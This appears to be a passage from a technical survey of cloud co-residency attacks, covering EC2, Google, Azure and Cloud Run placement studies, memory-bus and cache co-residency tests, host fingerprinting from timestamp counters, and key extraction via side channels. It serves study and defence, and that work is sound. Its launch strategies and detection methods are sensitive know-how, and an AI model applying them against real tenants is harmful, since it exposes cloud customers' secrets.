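The attack still did much better than chance. By the reference probability formula, an average of 300 to 400 probes corresponds to random placement over 300 to 400 hosts, compared with about 40 in 2008. The region had at least 20,000 hosts, assuming each ran no more than 32 VMs, the most that Xu and colleagues thought a host could hold. Much of the remaining advantage presumably came from knowing the victim's zone and type.

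The two experiments' results do not fit together well. Two groups of 20 VMs make 400 possible pairs, while one victim and 20 probes make only 20. If EC2 had placed VMs at random, reaching a chosen victim should have taken about 20 times as many rounds as finding any pair, or at least 100 rounds, but it took 15 to 20. The researchers do not explain this discrepancy. If they left the two unreachable targets out of their averages, reaching a chosen victim would have looked easier than it was, but probably not by enough to account for the difference.

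### Whether Amazon had changed its placement policy

Xu and colleagues concluded that Amazon had adjusted its placement policy to make co-residency harder. One of their reasons was that launch times no longer seemed to matter. They launched 20 micro VMs from one account and 20 from another, either at the same time or 10 minutes, one hour or four hours later, and counted how many launches it took to get a co-resident pair. The number was similar for all four delays.

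This is weak evidence of a change. The researchers repeated each test only five times, and the number of launches before a first success varies so much by chance that five repetitions would reveal only a large effect. The result was also not new, since the hourly probes of 2008 had not become less successful with time either. The overall success rate of the probes, however, had changed since then.

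EC2's growth could account for much of that. Xu and colleagues could no longer count hosts, but they found 59 whole racks that ran m1.small VMs, whereas the brute-force probes of 2008 had landed on just 78 hosts. They also noted that Amazon may have put different VM types on one host simply to waste less space. Amazon could have made these changes for ordinary business reasons, and the measurements can't distinguish that from deliberate hardening.

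### Finding a VM inside a VPC

A VPC controls which VMs can communicate and what they can learn about each other's addresses. It does not reserve hardware. One customer's VMs are spread over many racks, and any of their hosts may also run VMs from other VPCs. But attackers no longer know which zone and instance type to order, or whether a probe has landed in the right place.

Xu and colleagues tried to infer a target VM's zone and type from network delays. They rented 18 VMs, one of each of six types in each of three zones, and measured how long messages from each took to reach the target. They then compared the 18 delays with averages they had collected earlier for VMs of known zone and type, and chose the closest match.

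The zone was fairly easy to recognise because a message typically took about 1 to 1.4 milliseconds within a zone and about 2 to 2.3 milliseconds between zones. Differences between VM types were much smaller, but the method still identified both the zone and the type correctly for about 78% of 360 test VMs. Random guesses would have been right less than 6% of the time.

The researchers then launched probes of that type in that zone. They put the probes in a VPC too, in case EC2 placed VPC customers' VMs by different rules. They discarded any probe whose distance in hops from the 18 reference VMs differed from the target's. From the rest, they kept only probes with an exceptionally short delay to the target, shorter than for 99.9% of other VMs. Finally, they tested the survivors with a covert channel. At the rates they reported, 1,000 probes would have given these results:

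| Test | Share of probes that passed | Probes left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of hops from the reference VMs | 36.8% | 368 |
| Very short delay to the target | 2.1% | about 8 |
| Working covert channel with the target | 17.6% | 1 or 2 |

They reached 18 of 40 targets this way. Some took more than 1,000 probes and many hours.

A real attacker would have had more trouble, because the last test needs the victim's cooperation. Without it, they would have had about eight candidates per 1,000 probes, only one or two of which shared the victim's host.

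The delay test may also have rejected some successful probes. Xu and colleagues assumed that VMs on the same host would have unusually short delays, but Varadarajan and colleagues found no clear difference on EC2. Both results make sense if the delay mostly reflects how close two VMs are within the data centre, so that a short delay helps narrow the search but doesn't identify the host. This could explain some of the 22 failures, since wrong guesses about the zone or type would account for only about nine.

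### What could still work now

The 2008 method would now fail at its first step on EC2. No VMs remain on the old network, so a lookup from inside EC2 no longer returns another tenant's internal address. The roughly half a million VMs that Xu and colleagues found still exposed in 2015 have since shut down or moved to VPCs.

The retirement of the old network also broke part of the researchers' method, because the reference delays and useful hop counts came from VMs on that network. Every route they traced between two VPCs had exactly two hops, the first of them hidden, so counting hops would not have ruled out any probes. An attacker would now have to measure everything from inside VPCs.

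Delays might still reveal a target's zone, because messages between data centres take longer no matter how the provider assigns addresses. Guessing the target's VM type would be harder. The method relied on small differences in delay between six VM types that Amazon has since replaced, and Amazon has also moved EC2 to a new virtualization platform, Nitro. An attacker would need to collect new reference delays and might find that the differences no longer exist.

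Some targets reveal their region or zone in other ways, and an attacker can pay for more probes to cover several possibilities. It is harder to tell whether a probe shares the target's host, because addresses, traceroutes and round-trip times no longer show this. Researchers therefore turned to the hardware. If one VM slows down the host's memory, the other VMs on that host slow down too, whichever private networks they belong to.

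## Contention tests and launch results on EC2, Google Compute Engine and Azure

By 2015, researchers studying placement could no longer rely on network checks or on the hard-disk channel that had served as ground truth in 2008. The disk channel failed because many EC2 instance types had no local disk, and Google and Azure offered only solid-state local disks, which scattered reads barely slow down. Varadarajan and colleagues needed a test that worked on all three clouds, so they based it on main memory, which every VM on a host shares. They used it in the first placement study to cover Google Compute Engine and Azure as well as EC2.

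### A signal through the memory bus

Atomic processor instructions read a value from memory, change it and write it back in a single step, so no other program can alter the value in between. The processor usually does this inside its cache, by holding the small block of data that contains the value. If the value straddles two blocks, the processor may instead briefly lock the memory bus, the path to main memory, and other programs that need data from memory have to wait.

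A single lock is too short to notice, so one VM (the sender) triggers locks continuously while another (the receiver) times a fixed number of reads that miss the cache. If the reads take much longer when the sender is active, the two VMs share a host.

The test also works when the VMs run on different processors. Many servers have two processors in separate sockets, each with its own last-level cache, so a cache test misses any pair of VMs split between the two processors. But a lock on the memory bus slows both. On one of the researchers' own servers, reads took 3.61 times as long when sender and receiver were on the same processor, and 3.46 times as long when they were on different ones.

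Other customers' VMs also slow memory down at unpredictable moments. The researchers therefore alternated measurements with the sender active and idle, taking ten of each, so that this noise would affect both about equally. They counted a pair as co-resident only if both the mean and the median slowdown passed a threshold. The threshold was 2 on EC2 and Google, meaning reads had to take at least twice as long, and 1.5 on Azure, where the slowdown was smaller.

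These thresholds clearly separated co-resident pairs from other pairs on Intel machines. Some Azure hosts had AMD processors, where the result depended heavily on the exact threshold. For those hosts, the researchers added a second receiver, which counts how many locking operations it can complete, and accepted a pair if either receiver passed. They rechecked many of the pairs by hand and found no false positives. They had no independent way to find pairs that the test had missed, so the true co-residency rates may be somewhat higher than reported.

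The number of tests grows with the square of the number of VMs. Forty VMs form 780 pairs, which take about two hours to test one after another at ten seconds a pair. Eighty VMs form 3,160 pairs. To save time, the researchers tested many pairs at once, with each VM in only one pair at a time. Simultaneous tests can disturb each other when two senders on the same host both slow its memory, so the researchers retested every apparent match on its own. On one cloud, this method cut the average time per pair from 46.3 seconds to 2.4 seconds.

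The researchers tested every possible pair of VMs, including pairs within the same account, because they wanted to understand the placement policy. An attacker with 20 VMs and one target needs only 20 tests, but cannot run any code on the target.

### Testing a victim the attacker does not control

If the victim runs a public website, the attacker can measure the site's response times instead of using a receiver. The attacker's VM locks the memory bus while another computer requests pages from the site and times the replies. The requests have to cover more data than the cache can hold, or the web server could answer without going to main memory.

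Varadarajan and colleagues tried this on EC2 with a copy of a social-networking site. The site ran on three web servers, with a load balancer distributing visitors among them, and one of the servers shared a host with the attacking VM. They sent a set of 212 requests for pages, images and PDF files. The average response took 4.66 milliseconds with the attacking VM idle and 10.6 milliseconds with it active, about 2.3 times as long.

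A steady load from other visitors unexpectedly made the signal clearer, because each slow request held up the requests behind it and the delays accumulated. The gap between response times with and without the attack stopped growing at 750 to 1,000 simultaneous users, when the load balancer became the bottleneck and the site was slow even without the attack.

Adding web servers weakened the signal, and with nine servers it was too weak to use. Averaging could explain this. If the load balancer divided requests evenly and only one of the three servers slowed down, that server's average response time must have risen to about 22 milliseconds. The same slowdown on one of nine servers would raise the site's average only to about 6.6 milliseconds, which ordinary changes in traffic might also produce.

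The researchers started from a pair of VMs that they already knew to be co-resident, so they showed that the test can confirm a shared host but did not measure how often it would wrongly flag one of the many attacker VMs that landed on other hosts. The test is also more conspicuous than the 2008 check, which needed only two packets. It more than doubles the response time of a working website, and the attacker has to repeat it for each VM that might share the target's host.

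An attacker may also be able to recognise a victim by how it uses the hardware. According to *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments* (2024), Delimitrou and colleagues showed that the pressure a neighbouring VM puts on shared resources can be used to identify the application it is running with high accuracy, and Gulmezoglu and colleagues recognised applications on EC2 from their use of the last-level cache. This would help an attacker looking for a particular kind of software, but it does not establish whose VM it is, because many customers run the same web server or database.

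### Launches on three clouds

Between December 2014 and February 2015, Varadarajan and colleagues ran at least 190 launch experiments on each cloud. Each time, they launched 10, 20 or 30 VMs from one account as victims and at least as many from a second account as attackers, then tested for shared hosts. They mostly used each provider's small VM type in a popular US region and ran most combinations about nine times, across morning, afternoon and night.

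A run counted as a success if at least one attacker VM shared a host with at least one victim VM. This is an easier goal than reaching one chosen VM, and it suits an attacker whose target runs many interchangeable servers.

The table shows the average number of co-resident pairs per run. The last column gives the number expected if VMs were placed at random on 1,000 hosts (victims times attackers, divided by 1,000).

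| Victims and attackers | EC2, same time | EC2, 1 hour later | Google, same time | Google, 1 hour later | Azure, same time | Azure, 1 hour or more later | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 15.2 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 20 and 20 | 0 | 3.6 | 0.43 | 1.3 | 9.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 30 and 30 | 0 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 24.6 | 4.7 | 0.9 |

The best time to launch depended on the provider. On EC2, launching close together had seemed to help in 2008, but now VMs that the two accounts launched at the same time never shared a host in the main region. Waiting a few minutes greatly improved the attackers' chances. With 20 victims and 20 attackers, 30% of runs succeeded if the attackers started as soon as all the victims were running, 88% if they started five minutes later, and 86% after an hour. After about four hours, every run succeeded.

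On Google Compute Engine, too, an hour's delay between the victim and attacker launches roughly doubled or tripled the number of co-resident pairs. Simultaneous launches of 10 or 20 VMs on each side produced almost exactly as many pairs as random placement over 1,000 hosts would. Google's region was probably much larger than that, so even these launches may have done better than chance, but the comparison gives no evidence that they did.

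On EC2 and Google Compute Engine, attackers could still place VMs beside victims that had been running for 16 or 32 hours. The number of distinct co-resident pairs also grew over time, which suggests that other customers' VMs had shut down and freed space beside victims that attackers could not reach earlier. An attacker therefore did not need to launch VMs just as a victim started, which had also been true of EC2 in 2008.

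Azure did the opposite and put VMs together mainly when they started at the same time. It also packed them far more tightly, in one run placing 16 of the researchers' VMs on a single host. The results also include 64 co-resident pairs from a run with ten victims and ten attackers. Eight of each on one host would produce 64 pairs, so this may be the same run. Because a few crowded hosts can produce many pairs, the average of 15.2 pairs does not mean that attackers reached most of the victims.

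Launching more attackers helped on EC2 and Google but not on Azure. Against ten victims on Azure, ten attackers were almost twice as likely to succeed as 30. Runs with equal numbers of victims and attackers did best, and 90% to 100% of them succeeded when both sides started together. The researchers suggested that Azure grouped launch requests by size and sent similar ones to the same machines, but noted that Azure had no explicit way to launch several VMs at once, so it is unclear how it could have determined a group's size. Results also varied widely between runs, and the delayed launches on Azure are hard to compare with the others because slow testing stretched the intended one-hour delay to about three hours on average.

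### The odds of reaching one particular VM

An attacker can have a high success rate against 20 or 30 victims but poor odds against any one of them. The relevant measure is victim coverage, the fraction of a victim's running VMs that share a host with at least one attacker VM.

Varadarajan and colleagues never found more than two of their VMs on one EC2 host in the main region, so each co-resident pair there involved a different victim. An hour after the victims started, 20 attackers shared hosts with an average of 1.11 out of ten victims (11%) in one set of runs and 3.57 out of 20 (18%) in another. On Google, 20 attackers reached at most about 3% and 6% of victims, respectively.

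In 2008, about 20 probes reached 38% of victims on EC2. By this measure, the attack was two to three times harder by 2015, even though the newer study reported a success rate of 86% and the older one 40%. Attackers on EC2 still did five to nine times better than random placement over 1,000 hosts, which would have reached 2% of victims.

Xu, Wang and Wu's 2015 survey of EC2's old shared network averaged 300 to 400 probes per target, or a success rate of about 5% to 7% for each round of 20. As a rough comparison, Varadarajan and colleagues achieved 11% to 18% in VPCs. The two studies used different VM types and methods, so the difference may not mean much, but it gives no sign that moving into a VPC made a VM harder to land beside.

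### Region, time of day and type of VM

Smaller regions were much more exposed. When the researchers launched 30 attacker and 30 victim VMs with no delay between them, they averaged 12.3 co-resident pairs in a Google zone in western Europe, compared with 1.6 in the central US. On EC2, ten attackers launched an hour after ten victims reached an average of 1.67 of them in northern California and 0.44 in the eastern US. Except for simultaneous launches on EC2, almost every run in the smaller regions produced at least one pair. The researchers ran most of these combinations only about three times, but the difference is large and easy to explain, since a smaller region has fewer hosts.

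Over two days at the end of January 2015, two runs in Amazon's California region with 20 VMs on each side produced an unusual number of co-resident pairs. Three VMs from the same account also landed on one host, which the researchers never saw on EC2 at any other time. They suspected an internal incident at Amazon. If so, a provider's placement policy can fail temporarily, though an outsider could hardly plan for it.

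The time of day mattered less. Across all launches with a one-hour delay, EC2 runs succeeded 89% of the time between 2 a.m. and 10 a.m. Pacific time, 73% during the day and 60% at night. Google's success rate was highest at night, at 78%, and lowest during the day, at 61%. Time of day could plausibly have some effect, because the number of VMs on a cloud rises and falls with demand, but differences of this size could partly be chance.

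Medium-sized VMs also shared a host a few times on EC2 and Google, but the researchers did not measure a rate for them. All their main results concern one small VM type per cloud. They also used a single victim account throughout. If a provider considered the account when choosing a host, as some did in later years, the attacker and victim accounts may have been unusually likely to share one.

They also briefly tested one container service, Heroku, in addition to VMs. They scaled two applications to 30 instances each, five minutes apart. The two applications shared a host in six of ten attempts, and the experiment cost nothing.

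### Comparing the attacks with random placement

To compare strategies, Varadarajan and colleagues defined a normalised success rate, which is a strategy's success rate on the real cloud divided by its success rate under random placement over 1,000 hosts, as given by the reference probability formula. If any strategy scores above 1, the cloud has a placement vulnerability. The table shows the strategies they singled out, except one based on the time of day.

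| Launch strategy | Success rate | Random placement | Normalised success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure: 10 attackers soon after 10 victims | 100% | 10% | 10 |
| EC2 or Google, smaller region: 10 attackers some time after 10 victims | 100% | 10% | 10 |
| EC2: 20 attackers 5 minutes after 20 victims | 88% | 33% | 2.7 |
| EC2: 20 attackers about 4 hours after 20 victims | 100% | 33% | 3.0 |
| All three clouds: 30 attackers with the best delay after 30 victims | 100% | 60% | 1.7 |

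The scores are easy to misread. A strategy with 30 VMs on each side can score at most 1.7, because no success rate can exceed 100%. The scores also depend on the assumed number of hosts. With 50,000 hosts, random placement would succeed only 0.8% of the time with 20 VMs on each side, and the third strategy in the table would score 110 instead of 2.7.

The second measure was cost. The cost of a launch strategy is

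C = a × P × T

where a is the number of attacker VMs, P is the hourly price of one VM, and T is the time in hours that the attacker needs to launch them and test for shared hosts. On EC2, 20 small VMs at $0.026 an hour cost $0.52 for the single hour that a typical run took. The cheapest run of the study cost 14 cents, for ten VMs on Google for 17 minutes. The most expensive cost about $8, for 30 VMs on Azure for almost four and a half hours. By comparison, the 693 VMs needed for an even chance at one victim under random placement would have cost about $18 for an hour.

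Varadarajan and colleagues calculated how much more an attacker would have to pay under random placement to match each strategy. Their largest figure, $114, applies to the first two strategies in the table. They estimated that an attacker would need 688 VMs instead of ten, and most of the cost comes from keeping them running for the hours it takes to test them all.

This figure depends on a success rate that the experiments were far too small to establish. The 688 VMs correspond to a rate of 99.9%, because random placement can never guarantee success. The smaller regions had only about three runs with ten VMs on each side, and three successes in three runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 30%. On Azure, at least one of the nine runs produced no pair, so the rate there was at most eight in nine. Random placement would need about 220 VMs to match that rate, which reduces the saving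 to around $13 under the cost formula.

Several strategies on EC2 did clearly better than random placement even against a baseline of only 1,000 hosts, so the conclusion that attackers could beat random placement does not depend on the $114. The absolute costs may matter more than the savings, because almost anyone could afford even the most expensive launch.

### Landing beside a VM and stealing its key

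*Seriously, get off my cloud!* describes the key theft that WPI announced in October 2015. The team behind it also had to find VMs that shared a host before it could attempt the theft. İnci (2019), a member of the team, writes in *Micro-architectural Threats to Modern Computing Systems* that they launched 20 medium-sized VMs from each of four accounts in EC2's South American region.

The team first retried the checks from 2008, but none could still confirm a shared host. The 80 VMs shared only four first hops, and heavy disk writes slowed co-resident VMs by only 2% or 3%, probably because Amazon limited each VM's disk speed.

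A test based on the last-level cache did work. This cache is divided into many small sections, each of which held 20 blocks of data on these processors. A VM with a section to itself can store all 20 blocks before the cache starts to discard them, but fewer fit if another VM is filling the same section. The team ran this test on all 80 VMs at once, which left 22 candidates. They then compared the candidates to find out which ones shared a server, and found seven pairs and one group of three.

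İnci reports that, with the first account as the target, each of the 60 VMs in the other accounts had an 8.3% chance of landing beside one of its 20 VMs, which corresponds to five successes in 60 attempts. The 60 VMs therefore reached about 25% of the targets at most, compared with an expected 6% if they had been placed at random over 1,000 hosts. A given attacker VM had only about a 0.4% chance of landing beside one chosen target.

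The team recovered a complete 2,048-bit RSA key from one of its own VMs that shared a host with the attacking VM.

İnci also writes that VMs were more likely to share a host if the accounts launched them within a short time of each other. The other study found that simultaneous launches on EC2 never shared a host, but that the success rate rose sharply when launches were a few minutes apart. These findings could both be true if the WPI team's accounts also launched a few minutes apart. But İnci gives neither the intervals nor the rates, so the claim is weaker evidence than the systematic tests.

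The team also noticed that the clocks of VMs on the same host drifted by the same amount, to within 50 nanoseconds, and İnci suggested that this too could reveal a shared host. After the team ran heavy performance tests on the group of three, Amazon emailed each of the three accounts separately to say that its VM was on failing hardware and would have to shut down. The team assumed that its tests had triggered the warning. If so, Amazon's monitoring detected the slowdown but classified it as a hardware fault, and the emails confirmed that the three VMs shared a host.

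Inci, Gulmezoglu and colleagues (2016) extended the work to Google and Azure in *Co-location detection on the Cloud*, comparing three checks: the cache test, a lock on the memory bus, and a search for traces of the victim's software in the cache. They launched 80 VMs on each cloud and found four co-resident pairs on Google and four co-resident VMs on Azure. The four on Azure were all among the 40 that ran on the same processor model. Azure had given their accounts several processor models, and VMs on different models cannot share a host, so an attacker there might have needed several accounts or launches to reach the right kind of machine.

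These counts are not directly comparable with those of Varadarajan and colleagues, because the WPI team ignored pairs on different processors of the same host. It did so because a cache attack needs both VMs to use the same cache. On a two-processor machine in its laboratory, the team could tell whether two VMs were on the same processor by the length of the delay from a memory-bus lock. An attacker could therefore use the test to discard VMs that had reached the right host but the wrong processor.

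How well the memory-bus test works depends on the victim's software. In the laboratory, locking the bus made an Apache web server 4.28 times slower but slowed the encryption program GnuPG by only 29%, because GnuPG seldom needs data from main memory.

Searching the cache for traces of a victim's software can help an attacker recognise a co-resident target. The attacker sends a request that makes the victim decrypt a message, then watches the parts of the cache that the decryption code would use. On EC2, knowing how the processor assigns data to the cache reduced the number of places to watch from 20,480 to 320. Inci and colleagues confirmed a match by requesting another kind of encryption 100 times and looking for its traces too. The method needs no cooperation from the victim, and they concluded that targeted co-residency was still possible on major clouds. But they tested it on VMs they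 already knew shared a host, and did not measure how many launches an attacker would need to reach a target's host.

### What later measurements add

No later study appears to have repeated the 2015 experiments on ordinary VMs with separate attacker and victim accounts on all three clouds, so the published success rates are more than a decade old. Newer measurements cover parts of the problem.

EC2 no longer seems to always keep an account's VMs on separate hosts. In 2015, two VMs from one account never shared an EC2 host except on the two odd days in California. Clockwork (2022), a company that sells tools for measuring cloud performance, tested thousands of clusters of 50 VMs on AWS, Google and Azure and inferred from precise clock measurements which VMs shared a host. On AWS, it found up to three of a customer's VMs on one host fairly regularly, but four or more in only 0.3% of over 600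 clusters of one common VM family. On Google, one test cluster had seven VMs on the same host.

Clockwork studied network speed using only VMs that belonged to the same customer, so its results do not measure the odds of sharing a host with another customer's VM. They show that EC2's placement behaviour has changed since the attack studies. They also suggest that an attacker's VMs now occupy slightly fewer hosts than there are VMs, especially on Google.

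Neighbouring VMs still affect each other through shared hardware. *Optimizing CPU Cache Utilization in Cloud VMs with Accurate Cache Abstraction* (Tofigh, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a VM to measure, without the provider's help, how quickly its neighbours push its data out of the last-level cache. Tests on public clouds found that this pressure was common, changed over time and differed between the caches that a single VM used. The work aimed to help customers move work to a less crowded cache and did not try to identify the neighbours, but the cache checks of 2015 and 2016 rely on the same effect. It is less certain that the memory-bus test still works, since its published results come from processors of that period.

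The 2026 attack in *Rain* extracted data from another VM on ordinary Google VM types. To avoid exposing real customers, the researchers rented whole hosts and placed both VMs on them, so they did not have to find their victim. Google and Amazon confirmed that these hosts use the same hardware and software as shared ones and differ only in how VMs are allocated. The attack would therefore have worked against another customer's VM on a shared host, if the attacker could get a VM onto the same host.

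The attack could also have served as an unusually precise co-residency check until the two companies fixed the flaw. On AWS, the researchers used it to read hypervisor records showing that two other VMs were running on the host.

*From Colocation to Exfiltration* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reports that cloud providers still doubt that attackers can reach a chosen victim in practice. No recent published evidence settles the question for ordinary VMs. Researchers have turned instead to serverless platforms, as Shao and colleagues did in their attack on Azure Functions.

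## Placement attacks on serverless platforms: Google Cloud Run and Azure Functions

In their 2015 trial on the container service Heroku, Varadarajan and colleagues placed one application on the same host as another in six of ten attempts. They could easily check the result by comparing public IP addresses and the operating system's counts of hardware interrupts, which every container on a host could read.

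With ten attempts, the true success rate could have been from about 26% to 88%. The trial still showed that one customer's code could run on the same host as another's, even though the platform chose the hosts. Google and Microsoft run much larger services of this kind and hide more of the host from the containers, so researchers studying them needed to find a way to recognise a host first.

### What the customer no longer controls

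On a serverless platform, the customer uploads a small program, usually called a function or a service, and the platform starts containers to run it as requests come in. Customers who rent VMs can choose a zone and, through the instance type, a kind of processor. Google Cloud Run customers choose a region and a container size, and the platform picks the hosts, so an attacker has fewer launch settings to vary when trying to share a host with a victim.

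Containers are also short-lived. Cloud Run shuts down an idle container within about 15 minutes, so a victim's container may disappear before an attacker on the same host learns anything from it.

Other features of the platform make the attacker's work easier. An attacker who opens hundreds of connections to their own function quickly gets hundreds of containers, and pays little or nothing for them while they are idle. Many functions are part of public websites, so the attacker can often start the victim's containers by sending requests to the site.

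### Identifying a host by its boot time

*Everywhere All at Once* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) was the first comprehensive study of placement attacks on a public serverless platform, Google Cloud Run. At the time, Cloud Run ran containers by default inside gVisor, a program that handles their requests to the operating system. gVisor hid the host's network address, processor model and uptime.

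But gVisor does not stand between the container and the processor. Any program can use ordinary processor instructions to read the processor model and the timestamp counter, which starts at zero when the host boots and then rises at a fixed rate. Dividing the counter by its frequency gives the number of seconds since the host booted, and therefore

boot time = clock time − counter / frequency

For example, if a counter runs at 2 GHz (two billion steps a second) and has reached 5,184 trillion, the host booted 30 days ago. Hosts boot at different times because of maintenance, hardware failures and changes in demand. The boot time and processor model together therefore make a good host fingerprint, which code inside a container can use to identify the host.

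The researchers rounded the boot time to the nearest second. Much finer rounding produced different fingerprints for containers on the same host because of small measurement errors, while much coarser rounding produced the same fingerprint for different hosts that had booted at about the same time.

The weak point of the formula is the frequency. The processors on Cloud Run did not report it, so the researchers took it from the processor's name, such as "Intel Xeon CPU @ 2.00GHz". The true frequency of each host differs from this figure by a small, constant amount, which makes the calculated boot time drift:

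drift = time between measurements × frequency error / assumed frequency

If the assumed frequency of 2 GHz is 10 kHz too high, the calculated boot time drifts by about 0.43 seconds a day. The rounded value changes within about 2.3 days, so the host no longer matches its old fingerprint even though it has not restarted.

Zhao and colleagues followed hosts for up to a week and collected 212 records that each covered at least 24 hours. The drift was almost perfectly steady in every record. On average, 10% of the fingerprints expired within about two days, so most lasted long enough to track a host through several experiments. They also tried to measure the true frequency, which would have removed the drift, but on about a tenth of the hosts the measurements varied so much that two containers on the same host could calculate different boot times.

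The method does not work unchanged on Cloud Run's second-generation containers, which Google introduced in December 2022 and runs inside small VMs. When such a VM reads the counter, the processor subtracts the counter's value at the VM's start, so the formula gives the boot time of the VM instead of the host.

The subtraction does not change how fast the counter runs. The hypervisor also passes the host's measured frequency to the VM so that the VM can keep accurate time, and an attacker can read it there. Because each host's frequency is off by its own small amount, it can replace the boot time as a fingerprint. İnci's team had noticed a related effect on EC2, where the clocks of VMs on the same host drifted by the same amount.

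This second fingerprint is weaker because the system records the frequency only to the nearest kilohertz. Each value matched two hosts on average, and only 48% of the container pairs with matching fingerprints were on the same host. Two containers on the same host always had the same value, though, so a mismatch ruled out a shared host.

An attacker cannot look up the fingerprint of the victim's host, because only a program running on that host can read it. Fingerprints show how many hosts the attacker's own containers occupy and whether later launches land on the same hosts. This is enough to study the placement policy, but the attacker still needs a separate co-residency check to find the victim.

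### Testing hundreds of containers at once

To test the fingerprints' accuracy, Zhao and colleagues launched 800 containers at a time and determined which ones actually shared a host, using a covert channel through the processor's hardware random number generator. Other programs seldom use the generator, so a container that repeatedly finds it busy almost certainly shares a host with another container in the test.

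Testing every pair of the 800 containers separately, as the earlier memory-bus studies did with VMs, would have taken 319,600 tests. Even at a tenth of a second each, the tests would have taken 8.9 hours, and keeping all the containers running that long would have cost about $645.

The researchers avoided most of this by testing containers in groups. If several containers use the generator at once, and two on the same host are enough to cause a noticeable delay, then a container with no delay doesn't share its host with any of the others. A single test can therefore show that no two containers in a group share a host.

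If two or three containers show a delay, they must all be on one host, because it takes at least two containers on the same host to cause a delay. Four could be two pairs on separate hosts, so that result is ambiguous. More generally, if it takes m containers on a host to cause a noticeable delay, any group of up to 2m − 1 delayed containers must share a single host.

The researchers grouped containers by fingerprint. They first tested containers with the same fingerprint in batches of up to three, then linked the batches by testing one container from each. This exposed any fingerprint that belonged to more than one host. Next, they took one container from each confirmed host and tested them all together. A delay in any of them meant that a single host had produced two different fingerprints.

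When the fingerprints are accurate, the number of tests grows with the number of hosts, not the number of pairs of containers. Checking all 800 containers took one to two minutes and cost $1 to $3. The researchers ran this experiment five times in each of three US regions. The boot-time fingerprints were perfect in 14 of the 15 experiments and nearly perfect in the other.

As a shortcut on EC2, the WPI team had tested 80 VMs simultaneously to discard those that shared a host with none of the others. This would have discarded almost nothing on Cloud Run, where nearly every container shared a host with others from the same launch.

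### How Cloud Run seemed to choose hosts

Google does not disclose how Cloud Run places containers, so the researchers inferred the policy from repeated launches, mostly in the us-east1 region. A launch of 800 containers occupied 75 hosts, most of which ran 10 or 11 containers each. By contrast, researchers had rarely seen EC2 place two VMs from one account on the same host.

The researchers repeated the launch six times, waiting 45 minutes before each new one for the old containers to disappear. Cloud Run placed the new containers on nearly the same hosts each time. This also happened when each launch used a different, freshly built program, so the cause was probably not that the hosts still had a copy of the program.

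When the researchers switched to another account, their containers went to other hosts. Cloud Run therefore seemed to have a set of preferred hosts for each account, which the researchers called base hosts. Google may do this because a customer's programs often exchange data, which is faster on a shared host.

Under heavy demand, Cloud Run also used hosts outside the preferred set. When the researchers relaunched the same service after a shorter pause, some of the new containers went to these other hosts, and after six such launches their containers occupied 264 hosts. The effect disappeared if they waited more than 30 minutes or used a different service each time. It was also small when the launches were so close together that few old containers had shut down and Cloud Run needed few new ones.

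Zhao and colleagues concluded that Cloud Run tracks each service's recent demand and, when demand is high, moves some of the load to additional hosts, which they called helper hosts. The sets of helper hosts differed between services but overlapped.

Container size and time of day made no clear difference. All nine US regions behaved similarly, except that in us-central1, a much larger region, many containers moved to different hosts from one launch to the next.

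This account of the policy is inferred from outside the platform, and the researchers describe the role of demand as a hypothesis. But it explains why the length of the pause and the choice of service both mattered, which a simple shortage of room on the preferred hosts would not.

### Launching containers to reach a victim

Preferred hosts can help an attacker by keeping the victim's containers on a fairly small set of machines, but they also restrict the attacker's containers to a small set, which may not overlap with the victim's.

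Zhao and colleagues tested this with one attacker account and two victim accounts in three regions. They measured victim coverage, the share of the victim's containers that the attacker reached. In the naive strategy, they launched 4,800 containers from six services. In the other, they launched the same six services repeatedly so that high demand would push the containers onto more hosts, again ending with 4,800 running.

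The table gives the results for the two victim accounts in the same order in each cell. The last three columns refer to the second strategy, and the costs are for ordinary containers.

| Region | Hosts seen | Coverage, naive launch | Coverage, using high demand | Coverage, VM-based containers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| us-east1 | 474 | 0% and 0% | 97.7% and 99.7% | 87.3% and 88.7% | $24 |
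| us-central1 | 1,702 | 0% and 81% | 61.3% and 90% | 40.7% and 75.3% | $23 |
| us-west1 | 199 | 100% and 0% | 100% and 100% | 96% and 97.3% | $27 |

The naive strategy reached no victim containers in four of the six cases. It reached some in the other two because the attacker's and victim's preferred hosts happened to overlap. The second strategy reached most of the victim's containers in every case with ordinary containers. The number of victim containers (20 or 200) and their size made little difference.

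Cloud Run's placement exposed these victims less than random placement would have. If Cloud Run had scattered 4,800 attacker containers at random over 1,702 hosts, they would have occupied about 94% of the hosts and reached about 94% of a victim's containers. The attacker actually occupied 904 hosts in us-central1, or 53%, and reached 61% of one victim's containers and 90% of the other's.

By Varadarajan and colleagues' measure, this launch strategy did no better than chance. Cloud Run's preference for certain hosts held the attacker back, but its response to high demand removed much of that protection. The attack worked because containers were cheap and the pool of hosts was small. On EC2 in 2015, attackers had launched 20 or 30 VMs at a time in a far larger pool.

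In each region, the attacker reached a larger share of the victims' containers than of the hosts. In us-east1, for example, it occupied 59% of the known hosts but reached about 98% or more of the containers. The hosts that take the extra load may often be the preferred hosts of other accounts. The host count may also be too high, because a host whose fingerprint expired during the survey would have counted twice.

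All three accounts belonged to the researchers, and the victims ran test services. Two victim accounts are a small sample, and the gap between 61% and 90% in the same region suggests the result depends heavily on the account.

The $23 to $27 cost also assumes an account that can already run thousands of containers. According to Zhao and colleagues, cloud providers often limit new accounts, for example to 10 containers per service, and raise the limit only after several months of regular use. An attacker would first have to build up an account or take over an existing one.

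A second attack on the same victim could be easier because the victim's containers tend to return to their preferred hosts. An attacker who recorded the hosts' fingerprints during the first attack could concentrate on those hosts.

### From a shared host to signing secrets

In a follow-up study on Cloud Run, Zhao and colleagues started with containers that already shared a host and tried to extract a secret from ECDSA, a widely used digital signature algorithm. For each signature, the signer generates a new secret number, called a nonce. Someone who learns part of the nonce for each of several signatures can calculate the signer's private key and forge signatures.

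The victim used OpenSSL 1.0.1e, an obsolete version of a common encryption library. This version processes the nonce one bit at a time and runs slightly different code for a 0 than for a 1, so it reads instructions through a particular section of the cache once for one value and twice for the other. An attacker who monitors that section can work out the bits from the timing.

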